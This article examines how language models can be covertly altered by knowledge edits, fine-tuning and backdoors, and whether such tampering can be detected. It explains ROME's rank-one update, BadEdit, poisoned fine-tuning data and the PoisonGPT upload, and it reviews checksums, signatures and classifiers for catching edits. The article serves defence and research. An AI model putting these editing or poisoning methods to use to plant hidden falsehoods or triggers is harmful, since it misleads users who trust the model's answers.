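# Detecting Malicious Fine-Tuning and Knowledge Edits in Language Models: The Claim That No Method Exists and the Effort to Replicate the Attack

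## How a trained language model can be altered, and what detecting it requires

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them can change them afterwards. An attacker can change them to make the model state a chosen falsehood, or misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. The model otherwise works as before, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. Grác and Ukrop wrote in *Unpacking AI's black box*, a magazine article from the software company Red Hat, that no method exists for detecting such changes. Whether they are right depends on what counts as detection and on what the person checking the model has to work with.

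### From weights to words

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One example is Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that Bulut (2026) experimented on in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The model's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, each with its own vector, a list of 640 numbers. The lookup table of these vectors takes up 168 million of the model's 268 million weights. The other 100 million are in 18 layers. Each input token's vector passes through the layers in order, and every layer adds something to it. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state, or activation.

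A layer has two main blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one score z per token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

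p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", an unaltered model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The program picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. Changing the fact means changing the weights so that a different token has the highest probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

Some detection methods examine a model's weights, and others examine its hidden states. The weights don't change with the input, and an inspector can read them from a file without running the model. Hidden states exist only while the model processes text, so an alteration that acts on only one kind of text may barely change them until someone supplies text of that kind.

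### Edits, fine-tuning and backdoors

A knowledge edit is a direct, calculated change to a few weight matrices that makes the model state a different fact. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit by an input x_e and an output y_e that the starting model f_0 does not give for x_e. The edited model f_e should meet three conditions.

- Reliability: f_e(x_e) = y_e, so the model now gives the new answer.
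- Generality: it gives the new answer for similar inputs too, such as paraphrases of the question.
- Locality: for unrelated inputs, it still gives the answers that f_0 gave.

Engineers want locality so that they can correct one outdated fact without changing others. But locality also makes a malicious edit harder to detect, because the more local the edit is, the fewer test questions will reveal anything odd. Grác and Ukrop give the example of a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Boston, and a more harmful example in which a particular company always passes checks for money laundering.

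Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it usually changes many weights slightly. Most fine-tuning is routine, such as when a firm trains a general model on its own contracts or code. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that requires less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. It adds two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 640 by 640 and the adapter has rank 8, then B is 640 by 8 and A is 8 by 640, so the adapter holds 10,240 numbers, compared with 409,600 in W. A publisher can ship the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the weights. After a merge, nobody can simply separate the adapter from the weights without a copy of the original W.

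The methods differ widely in how much data they need and how many weights they change. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the dangers of editing, compares what each needs to change a single fact. Full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and changes every weight. LoRA takes hundreds of examples and adds new weights equal to about 1% of the model. ROME, an editing method from 2022 that rewrites one fact by altering one matrix, needs a single example and modifies at most 1% of the weights. Its successor MEMIT, which can write many facts at once across several layers, modifies at most 3.4%.

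A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In Bulut's main experiment, the trigger was a project name in a sentence such as "This is for the Beech trial." When the prompt contained that name, the model wrote code that sent web requests to a different host from the one the task named. Otherwise, the code was correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list other kinds of trigger: long text templates, themes, a switch of language, and vectors that correspond to no word. Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Bulut counted a model as backdoored only if this rate was at least 95% on prompts with the trigger and the behaviour almost never appeared on other prompts.

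These categories overlap, because a backdoor is a behaviour, while editing and fine-tuning are ways of changing weights. An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples or by using an editing method. BadEdit, an editing method described by Li and colleagues, treats the link between trigger and response as a fact to write into the model, and needs only about 15 samples. Harmful fine-tuning does not always involve a trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Much of this is done openly, and the person running such a model may have wanted those changes. For the purposes of detection, fine-tuning is malicious when it gives a model harmful behaviour that its users do not know about or want.

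### Who could make the change

The developer and any employee with access to the weights have the most freedom to alter a model. They can edit it, fine-tune it or plant a backdoor in it before its first release.

Anyone who redistributes an open-weight model can alter it first. Youssef and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The attacker downloads a well-known model, fine-tunes it to summarise news articles, adds a few false facts, and uploads the result as an improved version, perhaps under a name close to the original's. The model may indeed write better summaries. Hugging Face does not check whether the stated training accounts for every change to the model, and a user who notices a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary language-model error.

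An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data can alter a model without touching its weights directly, by mixing bad examples into the dataset the victim trains on. According to Li and colleagues, research on attacks assumes this kind of access more often than any other. It doesn't allow a calculated edit to a chosen matrix, but it works well for planting backdoors. In Bulut's experiments, poisoned examples made up between 4% and 22% of the fine-tuning data.

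### Four questions behind one word

Checking whether a model's weights have changed is easy with a trustworthy reference. A checksum such as SHA-256 condenses a file into a short digest, and any change to the file will, for practical purposes, produce a different digest. But a match shows only that the file is identical to an expected copy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum delivered with a malicious model does not make the model benign, and that signatures and provenance records do not check the same thing as tests of behaviour. Checksums also stop being useful when a change is expected, because a fine-tuned model will fail the comparison with its parent no matter who trained it.

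Locating a change means identifying which layers or matrices differ from the original model. An inspector who has the original can find them immediately by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Without it, the inspector has to look for weights that seem statistically out of place. Knowing the location can help undo an edit, but it doesn't by itself show which fact was altered.

To say what a change does, an inspector has to name the false fact, the trigger or the planted behaviour. Partial answers are common and can still be useful. For example, Bulut's method, which translates a weight change into the words it favours, can reveal the new web host, but its design prevents it from revealing the phrase that triggers the redirect.

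The weights alone cannot show whether a change was malicious, since updating the name of a prime minister and planting a lie about one can use the same calculation. Bulut measured how much the judgment depends on context by giving a language model a one-page summary of each weight change and a brief stating what the customer had ordered. The model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when the brief forbade any change of host, but only 1 of the 47 when the brief allowed that same redirect. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics*, the page for a project on injected facts, also treats telling malicious changes from legitimate updates as a separate and critical difficulty.

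Buyers of models often want a check that involves all four. They know the weights changed because they ordered fine-tuning, and they want to confirm that nothing else was done to the model. Grác and Ukrop identify this as a check that organisations need.

### What the defender has to work with

Which of the questions a defender can answer depends heavily on access.

| What the defender holds | Typical case | What it allows |
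|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A customer who uses a model over the internet | Asking questions and reading the answers, sometimes with token probabilities |
| The suspect weights | Someone who downloaded a model of unclear origin | Reading the weights, running the model, recording hidden states, training it further |
| The suspect weights and the original model | A team that ordered a fine-tuned version of a model it already had | All of the above, and subtracting one set of weights from the other |
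| Both models and the fine-tuning data | A company that fine-tunes models on data from its customers | All of the above, and reading the examples behind the change |

Testing a model's outputs is a poor way to find a backdoor, because a test reveals it only if the input contains the trigger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's weights can mount stronger attacks on it, interpret its workings more thoroughly and fine-tune it themselves, while documents and data from the development process help them choose what to test. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset to catch harmful fine-tuning before deployment. Outside auditors of the leading companies' models seldom have that much access. *Frontier AI Auditing*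 (2026) reports that their access is often limited to outputs and remains at the developer's discretion.

Researchers usually classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. Li and colleagues use grey-box to mean access to the probabilities of output tokens. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for access that can also include some activation patterns, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. The latter paper includes the training data in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* excludes it. None of the labels specifies whether the defender has the original model, which may matter most when checking a fine-tuned or edited copy.

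Whether an investigator has a clean model for comparison depends partly on the attacker's position. If a redistributor altered a public model, the original is probably still available for download, provided the redistributor named the right one. Someone who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data should have the dataset and the model from before and after training. If the developer tampered with the model before its first release, outsiders have no clean version.

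Defenders may have other resources. In Bulut's setting, the defender could fine-tune the original model on its own clean data to learn what a normal change looks like. It did not know the trigger and had no collection of backdoored models to learn from. A detector that needs such a collection, made with the same kind of attack, relies on stronger assumptions about the attacker.

### False alarms and rare events

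Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of tampered cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but also raises more false alarms. In Bulut's main test, the true positive rate was 85% (40 of 47) and the false positive rate was 2.2% (7 of 320).

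Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose two tampered models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The tampered model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and ranking every tampered model above every clean one would give 1.

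A high AUROC can be misleading. If a detector scores 5% of clean models above every tampered model and the other 95% below every tampered model, its AUROC is 0.95, but it cannot catch any tampered model without also flagging that 5% of clean models.

A detector's false positive rate matters more when tampering is rare. As a hypothetical example, if 10 of 10,000 models have been tampered with, a detector that catches 99% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag, on average, 9.9 of the tampered models and about 100 of the clean ones. About ten in eleven of its alarms would therefore be false. With the rates from Bulut's test, there would be about 227 alarms, of which 8 or 9 would be correct.

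Such a detector is still useful for narrowing 10,000 candidates to 110, which can then go through a slower, more resource-intensive examination. But its alarm is weak evidence that any single model has been altered. The same problem arises when a detector checks the facts in one model one at a time, since an edited model may hold one planted falsehood among many thousands of unaltered facts.

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A detector that raises no false alarms on 20 clean models could still have a false positive rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

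## The Red Hat and Brno project and its claim that no detection method exists

In the winter 2025-26 issue of Red Hat Research Quarterly (2025), Marek Grác and Martin Ukrop wrote that "we currently have no methods for detecting this malicious-fine tuning in any way". Both work for Red Hat Research, which runs the company's joint projects with universities. Most of their article is about the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured record of a model's origin, training data and later changes. The claim about detection appears in a sidebar on ROME, an editing method that rewrites one fact by altering one matrix. Grác and Ukrop added that Red Hat and Brno University of Technology, in Czechia, were replicating the attack on modern language models to develop detection methods.

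In the main text they wrote that nobody has a large dataset of malicious models, or an exhaustive set of models paired with AIBOMs, on which to test a detector. Researchers need tampered models to train a detector that learns from examples, and to measure how much tampering any detector misses, even one that follows a fixed rule. Clean models are easier to find, but someone has to confirm that they are clean.

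Grác and Ukrop call a ROME edit "malicious fine-tuning", which conflates two techniques. Fine-tuning usually shifts many weights slightly, while ROME makes one calculated change to a single matrix. Taken literally, the claim covers only ROME edits, since "this" refers to the attack in the sidebar. But the main text also discusses hidden fine-tuning in general, so a reader could easily take the claim to cover that too. A detector that catches ROME edits would refute the literal claim but barely weaken the broader one.

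### Two mistakes about ROME's history

The sidebar mistakenly credits ROME's inventors with uploading an edited model to Hugging Face. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the company Mithril Security uploaded it in a 2023 demonstration. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used ROME to plant a false fact about the moon landing in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the group EleutherAI. They uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", and Hugging Face disabled the repository after they publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Red Hat Research credits the right people on its own project page, so the mistake seems to be a slip in the article.

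Grác and Ukrop also wrote that ROME was initially demonstrated only on GPT-2, a model family from 2019. But *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the ROME paper, included an edit to GPT-J. That model has 6 billion weights, four times as many as GPT-2 XL, the other model they edited. In a later version, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 facts in GPT-J, and the false answer became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases. Grác and Ukrop are right that the method can fail and that it involves chance, because it averages over a few randomly generated texts, but it rarely failed on GPT-J.

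Neither mistake affects whether detection methods exist. The one about GPT-2 makes the replication look like a bigger step than it is, since ROME's inventors had already shown that the attack worked beyond that family. But GPT-J dates from 2021, and success on it doesn't guarantee success on models of a newer design.

### What the project has made public

The project is called LLM Forensics. It began in 2025 as a collaboration between Red Hat and Security@FIT, a research group at the Brno university's Faculty of Information Technology. Red Hat Research lists four objectives:

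- to find the footprint that ROME-like edits leave in a model's weights;
- to test how well current security, auditing and monitoring tools catch such edits;
- to set criteria for telling malicious injections from legitimate changes;
- to design and prototype ways of detecting the attacks and repairing the damage.

The plan to test current tools is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that nothing can detect an edit, because the partners would have little left to evaluate if they had already established that. Grác and Ukrop cite no evaluation of these tools and no search of the literature on detection.

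Jakub Reš, a doctoral student supervised by Kamil Malinka, works on the project through a research internship at Red Hat and credits Ukrop and Grác with starting the collaboration. Brno University of Technology's *How can we detect manipulation by large language models (LLMs)?* (2026), a news item from May, divides his work into prevention and detection. Prevention uses cryptography and digital signatures to protect a model from its source to its users. Detection looks for undisclosed changes by studying the model's behaviour, how much someone has modified it, and how the modification affects its internal states. The university did not specify whether Reš assumes access to the original model.

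Reš and Matej Olexa, also from the Brno faculty, were scheduled to speak at DevConf.CZ, an open source conference in Brno, on 18 June 2026. Red Hat Research's *DevConf.cz in your future?* (2026) describes their talk as being about updating facts efficiently. According to the abstract, DevConf.CZ's *Surgery on a Brain* (2026), they planned to edit "state-of-the-art models" live with their own open-source toolkit and to cover cases where ROME's assumptions fail. They had evidently made some progress on the replication by that summer, but the abstract does not name the models, give success rates or mention a method for detecting edits.

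No detection results from the project appear to be public. In August 2026 the publications section of the project page was empty. A second university notice, Brno University of Technology's *Manipulation of LLMs?* (2026), came out a week after the talk and only describes the collaboration again. The toolkit has no public repository that is easy to find. A student thesis in Czech might contain unpublicised results, but for now the project's work neither supports nor undermines the claim in the sidebar.

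### Checking a model against its bill of materials

Software companies already use a software bill of materials, a structured inventory of the components in a program, to check for licensing problems and known security flaws. An AIBOM would be a similar inventory for a model, covering its training data, hardware, software libraries, and any fine-tuning.

At the time of the article, no AIBOM standard was in wide use. Grác and Ukrop described two candidates. The software standards group SPDX and the Linux Foundation had added fields for AI, such as the energy used in training, to their existing format. This extended format was available for prototypes but left out the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which some European legislation regulates. MITRE, an American research organisation, was leading work on a more complex standard with Red Hat and other partners, but the standard's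 fields were not yet final.

Either form is hard to fill in. Some details, such as library versions and the amount of computation, are often available only during training, and the company that fine-tuned a model may have no connection with the one that built it. Red Hat was developing a tool to guide teams through the process, at first with manual data entry.

An AIBOM is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and an attacker will leave out the malicious edit. Grác and Ukrop therefore want users to be able to check a model against its AIBOM, and they propose several checks, only some of which require running the model.

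The simplest check compares the model's input vectors with the format expected for its declared parent. For example, a model supposedly derived from Gemma 3 270M should have vectors of 640 numbers. This check would expose a crude lie about a model's parentage but not a ROME edit, which leaves the input vectors unchanged.

A more advanced check measures how much each layer differs from the parent model's. Grác and Ukrop suggest as a rule of thumb that fine-tuning should change the later layers most and the early layers least, so large differences in the early layers are suspicious. They cite no study for this rule and give no error rates.

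The pattern is somewhat intuitive, because early layers do general work on the input that most tasks need, while later layers are closer to the choice of the next word. But it also depends on how someone trains the model. An engineer can freeze some layers or attach LoRA adapters only to chosen ones. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a layer with small gradients may still change about as much as the others. Teaching a model a new language can also require new tokens, which means legitimate changes at the input. A legitimately fine-tuned model could fail this check for any of these reasons.

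A maliciously edited model could also pass it. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to reworded prompts when made in the 18th of its 48 layers. The 17 layers before that would be identical to the original model's, which under the rule is a good sign. An inspector with the original would still find the edit by subtracting the weights and seeing that only one matrix had changed. Finding the edit becomes much harder if the attacker also fine-tunes the whole model, because the edit is then one change among many.

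The rule is probably better suited to testing whether a model descends from its declared parent. If someone trained the model separately, its early layers will usually look nothing like the declared parent's. Grác and Ukrop also mention this use, but confirming a model's parent doesn't rule out a hidden edit.

One check that requires running the model is testing its safety features with prompts designed to bypass them. Grác and Ukrop also suggest tests for particular uses, such as trying to extract personal data, but consider these too specialised for a standard AIBOM check. None of these tests would reveal a planted falsehood unless a prompt happened to touch on it.

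### What a hash or a signature settles

Comparing a file's hash, or checksum, such as SHA-256, with the original's reveals any change to the file, but only if the original hash is trustworthy. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often also replace the hash published beside it.

A digital signature addresses this weakness. The publisher computes the digest and signs it with a private key that nobody else has. The user computes the digest of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has changed the file, the check fails, and the attacker cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key.

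In a guide for developers, Red Hat (2026) recommends identifying each LoRA adapter by its SHA-256 digest, since a label such as "latest" may later point to a different file. It also recommends keeping adapters in a private registry, recording who trained each one, from what base model and on what data, and signing the result. The signing tools already exist, and the guide treats the failure to use them for adapters as the problem to fix.

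Signatures work well against someone who alters a file on its way to the user, but they offer no protection against an employee who edits the weights before the developer signs them, because the tampered model then gets a valid signature. If a community contributor signs a fine-tuned version, users learn who made it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the contributor slipped in a false fact along with the advertised improvement.

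The PoisonGPT upload shows that much also depends on the user. Anyone who had checked the file against a digest from EleutherAI would have noticed the difference. But "EleuterAI" could have validly signed its own upload, and anyone who overlooked the missing "h" would have found the signature reassuring.

A digest also doesn't show how large or how harmful a change is. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory changes the digest as completely as inserting a false fact does. Someone checking a fine-tuned model needs a way to confirm that the declared training accounts for the whole difference between the model and its parent.

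Huynh and Hardouin argued that publishing the training data and code would not prove that they had produced a given model. Randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the exact weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much. They were developing a tool, AICert, to prove cryptographically that a given dataset and program had produced a given model. They had a product to promote, but the proposal does address undeclared edits made after training. It would not help if the declared dataset were poisoned, since the proof would correctly link the model to bad data.

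Signing therefore doesn't remove the need to test the model itself, and Red Hat recommends adversarial tests before an adapter is used. In the same guide, Red Hat describes a backdoor that responds only to content that looks confidential, and acknowledges that this selectivity makes the backdoor hard to find through evaluation alone.

### What researchers had already published

Youssef and colleagues presented their position paper on knowledge editing in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. They share Grác and Ukrop's concern about malicious edits, but they also review detection methods published in 2024, more than a year before the Red Hat article.

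Much of their case rests on how easy editing has become. Free software libraries include worked examples that someone with little programming experience can adapt. The editing method MEND can change ten facts in a 7-billion-weight Llama model in less than seven seconds, once an attacker has trained the auxiliary network it uses. MEMIT, which needs no such network, takes almost 170 seconds.

They also cite examples of harm. In experiments on Llama 3, injecting a single gender-biased sentence increased the model's bias in most of the other categories tested, which included race and religion. Another team used ROME to write one unethical response into a model and found that it then gave more unethical responses on other topics. These effects are serious, but they weaken the argument that edits are stealthy. An edit that spreads this widely could show up in an ordinary test for bias or safety,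 though a false answer to one obscure question probably wouldn't.

Youssef and colleagues answer several objections, including that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. Some single ROME edits have made a model collapse, and long series of ROME or MEMIT edits have made models forget earlier edits and eventually become unusable. The authors reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses, and that the damage has mostly appeared in this one family of methods. An attacker who wants to plant one falsehood also doesn't need a long series of edits.

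Another objection is that most people use proprietary models, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues respond that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a proprietary model. They also address the objection that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, replying that many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a single targeted edit may not create.

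Their review of countermeasures bears most directly on the Red Hat claim. In 2024 some of the same researchers trained simple classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's hidden states and output probabilities. The classifiers worked, especially on edits made with ROME and similar methods. Another team distinguished harmless updates from edits that introduced misinformation, bias or offensive content. So the research literature already included methods for detecting ROME edits when Grác and Ukrop wrote that there were none.

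Youssef and colleagues nevertheless consider the practical benefit limited. The classifiers had trouble with edits made by MALMEN, a method that trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes, particularly when the test facts came from a different source than the training facts. Training them requires a set of facts already known to be edited or unedited, and using them requires a list of inputs to check. Someone who suspects a false claim about a particular company can test that claim, but someone who has just downloaded a model and has no specific suspicion has no obvious place to start. Several of them had worked on these classifiers, which makes their modest assessment more convincing.

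They call instead for methods that examine the weights, determine whether anyone has edited the model, and identify which facts have changed. Methods for undoing edits were even less developed. The one they discuss had been tried only on IKE, which puts the false information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

Some of their other proposals would make tampering harder. Model-sharing sites could verify that a published model came from the training its uploader describes. Developers could try to train models that lose their general abilities when anyone edits them without a private key, although the authors concede that this may be difficult. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. The badge would encourage honest publishers to be open, but an attacker could declare nothing or declare only the harmless edits.

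### Three readings of "no methods"

Grác and Ukrop wrote that "we" have no methods, so they may have meant only that their own team had none. If they meant the whole field, the sentence has at least three possible meanings, which require different evidence.

The claim could mean that nobody has published a method for detecting a ROME edit, but the classifiers from 2024 refute that. The words "in any way" are also too strong, because a user who has a trusted original can detect a change by comparing hashes and locate it by subtracting the weights.

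The claim could mean that no method works on modern models. The article's emphasis on replication suggests something like this, and a classifier that succeeded on older models would not disprove it. To settle the matter, researchers need to test whether ROME and its successors still work on newer models, and then whether detectors can recognise the edits, including those made by methods not covered in the detectors' training.

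The claim could also mean that no method is ready for a company to use on a model it has just downloaded. The company may have no clean original and no list of suspicious facts, and the attacker may know which detector it uses. The detector would also need a false positive rate low enough to make its alarms worth acting on. A successful experiment on a few hundred known edits would be encouraging but would leave most of these requirements untested.

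## How rank-one editing rewrites one fact, and the PoisonGPT demonstration

ROME, the editing method behind the attack in Red Hat's sidebar, makes a model give a new answer about one subject by changing one matrix in one layer. ROME's inventors edited GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on a single graphics card. The method calculates the change with a formula instead of a long training run, so anyone can work out what an edit adds to the weights and which other answers it is likely to affect.

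### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a model that cause it to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used causal tracing, which runs the model on the same sentence under three conditions.

- In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record every hidden state.
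- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the sentence describes, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information that the model needed for its answer.

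Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They had expected hidden states at the end of the sentence to matter, since the model produces its answer there, but they also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single hidden state there, around the 15th of 48 layers, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

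They then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks only 1.6. They inferred that when the model reaches the end of a name, MLP blocks in the middle layers add stored information about the subject to the hidden state, and attention blocks in later layers then carry that information to the end of the sentence. Some names didn't fit this pattern. With "Windows Media Player", for instance, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word.

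Causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that by only 0.1 percentage points. At every layer they tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the maximum possible increase in the false answer's probability. The edits succeeded even though many of the facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change.

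A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer. An inspector could find an edit in almost any layer, but an attacker has reason to prefer the middle ones, because edits there carry over best to reworded questions.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME changes W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP block. W multiplies its input vector k, and the block adds the product Wk to the token's hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores the value Wk under the key k. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value holds some of what the model has stored about it. One matrix can hold many such pairs, but only approximately.

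To edit a fact, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer. It gets the key by running the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. Averaging keeps the edit from depending on one context.

An optimisation algorithm searches for the new value, v, a vector that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the MLP block's output at the end of the subject's name. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes the phrase "[subject] is a". Without this penalty, an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris might also stop the model from describing it as a tower. The model's weights don't change during the search.

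ROME now has to find a new matrix W' that returns v for the key k. Many matrices would do this, and most would ruin the other pairs. Meng and colleagues choose the one that keeps the total squared error on the existing pairs as small as possible. Let K be a matrix with the existing keys as its columns, let V hold their values, and let C = KKᵀ. They assume that W already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, which implies that

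WC = VKᵀ

Requiring W'k = v adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint):

W'C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into W'k = v gives the vector Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

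The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix now returns. The added matrix is a column, Λ, multiplied by a row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name, and an inspector can look for this pattern in the weights.

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with k = (1,0) and v = (3,2). The unedited matrix gives Wk = (1,0), so the gap between v and Wk is (2,2). The divisor is 1, so Λ is also (2,2). The added matrix has rows (2,0) and (2,0), and W' has rows (3,0) and (2,1). Multiplying W' by k gives (3,2), which is v. The key (0,1) still gives (0,1) because it is orthogonal to k.

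### How C protects other facts

Real keys overlap, so the edit can disturb other keys' outputs, and C determines which ones. The output for any other key q changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. Using C⁻¹k instead of k minimizes the sum of the squared changes over the existing keys while still giving v for k.

Suppose ordinary text produces the key (1,1) four times as often as either (1,0) or (0,1). A sample of six keys in these proportions gives a C with rows (5,4) and (4,5). Using the identity matrix instead would shift the output for (1,1) by (2,2), as much as for k itself. With the right C, the added matrix has rows (2,−1.6) and (2,−1.6). The key k still gives (3,2), but the output for (1,1) shifts by only (0.4,0.4). In exchange, the output for the rarer key (0,1) shifts by (−1.6,−1.6). The total squared change in output over the six keys is 14.4, compared with 40 using the identity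 matrix.

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 vectors that GPT-2 XL or GPT-J computed while processing Wikipedia articles. They could use an average because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change W'. The protection is statistical, so a fact whose key resembles few vectors in the sample gets little of it, and no choice of C can fully protect a subject whose key is almost the same as k.

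### ROME's original results

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with prompts for checking each edit. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University changes from Ankara to Glasgow. The record includes reworded questions about the university, to check that the edited model answers Glasgow, and questions about other Ankara institutions, such as the Turkish Historical Society, to check that it hasn't moved them too. The table gives their results for 2,000 facts in GPT-J.

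| Method | New answer more probable than true one | Same, for reworded prompts | True answer still more probable for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Simple fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new answer but also made it give that answer for most similar subjects. Limiting the size of the change protected those subjects, but then the edit often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems, which makes it attractive to an attacker. Its edits still affected more than the target fact, lowering the score for similar subjects by about four points, but that drop is too small to stand out in ordinary use.

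Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

An edit works in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the formula, the key comes from the subject's name, so a question that never mentions the subject may not produce a similar key.

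Related facts also change unevenly. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included Loch Lomond, so the new location had affected more than one answer. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this more systematically with about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the edited model should also

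- name Prince as a sibling of that person;
- give the right profession when someone asks what Prince's siblings do;
- include the new person among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the same answer for his full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- still name the siblings he already had;
- still name the same mother.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found that the methods did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models did better, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. These failures are a serious weakness for someone trying to correct a model, but they could help someone inspecting one, because an edited model may contradict itself when asked about the same fact in different ways. However, the inspector would first have to suspect the right subject, and unedited models contradict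 themselves too.

### Other ways to make an edit

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts and didn't intend it for making many edits. Later methods mostly keep ROME's keys and values but change how many facts an editor can write and how much damage the edits do.

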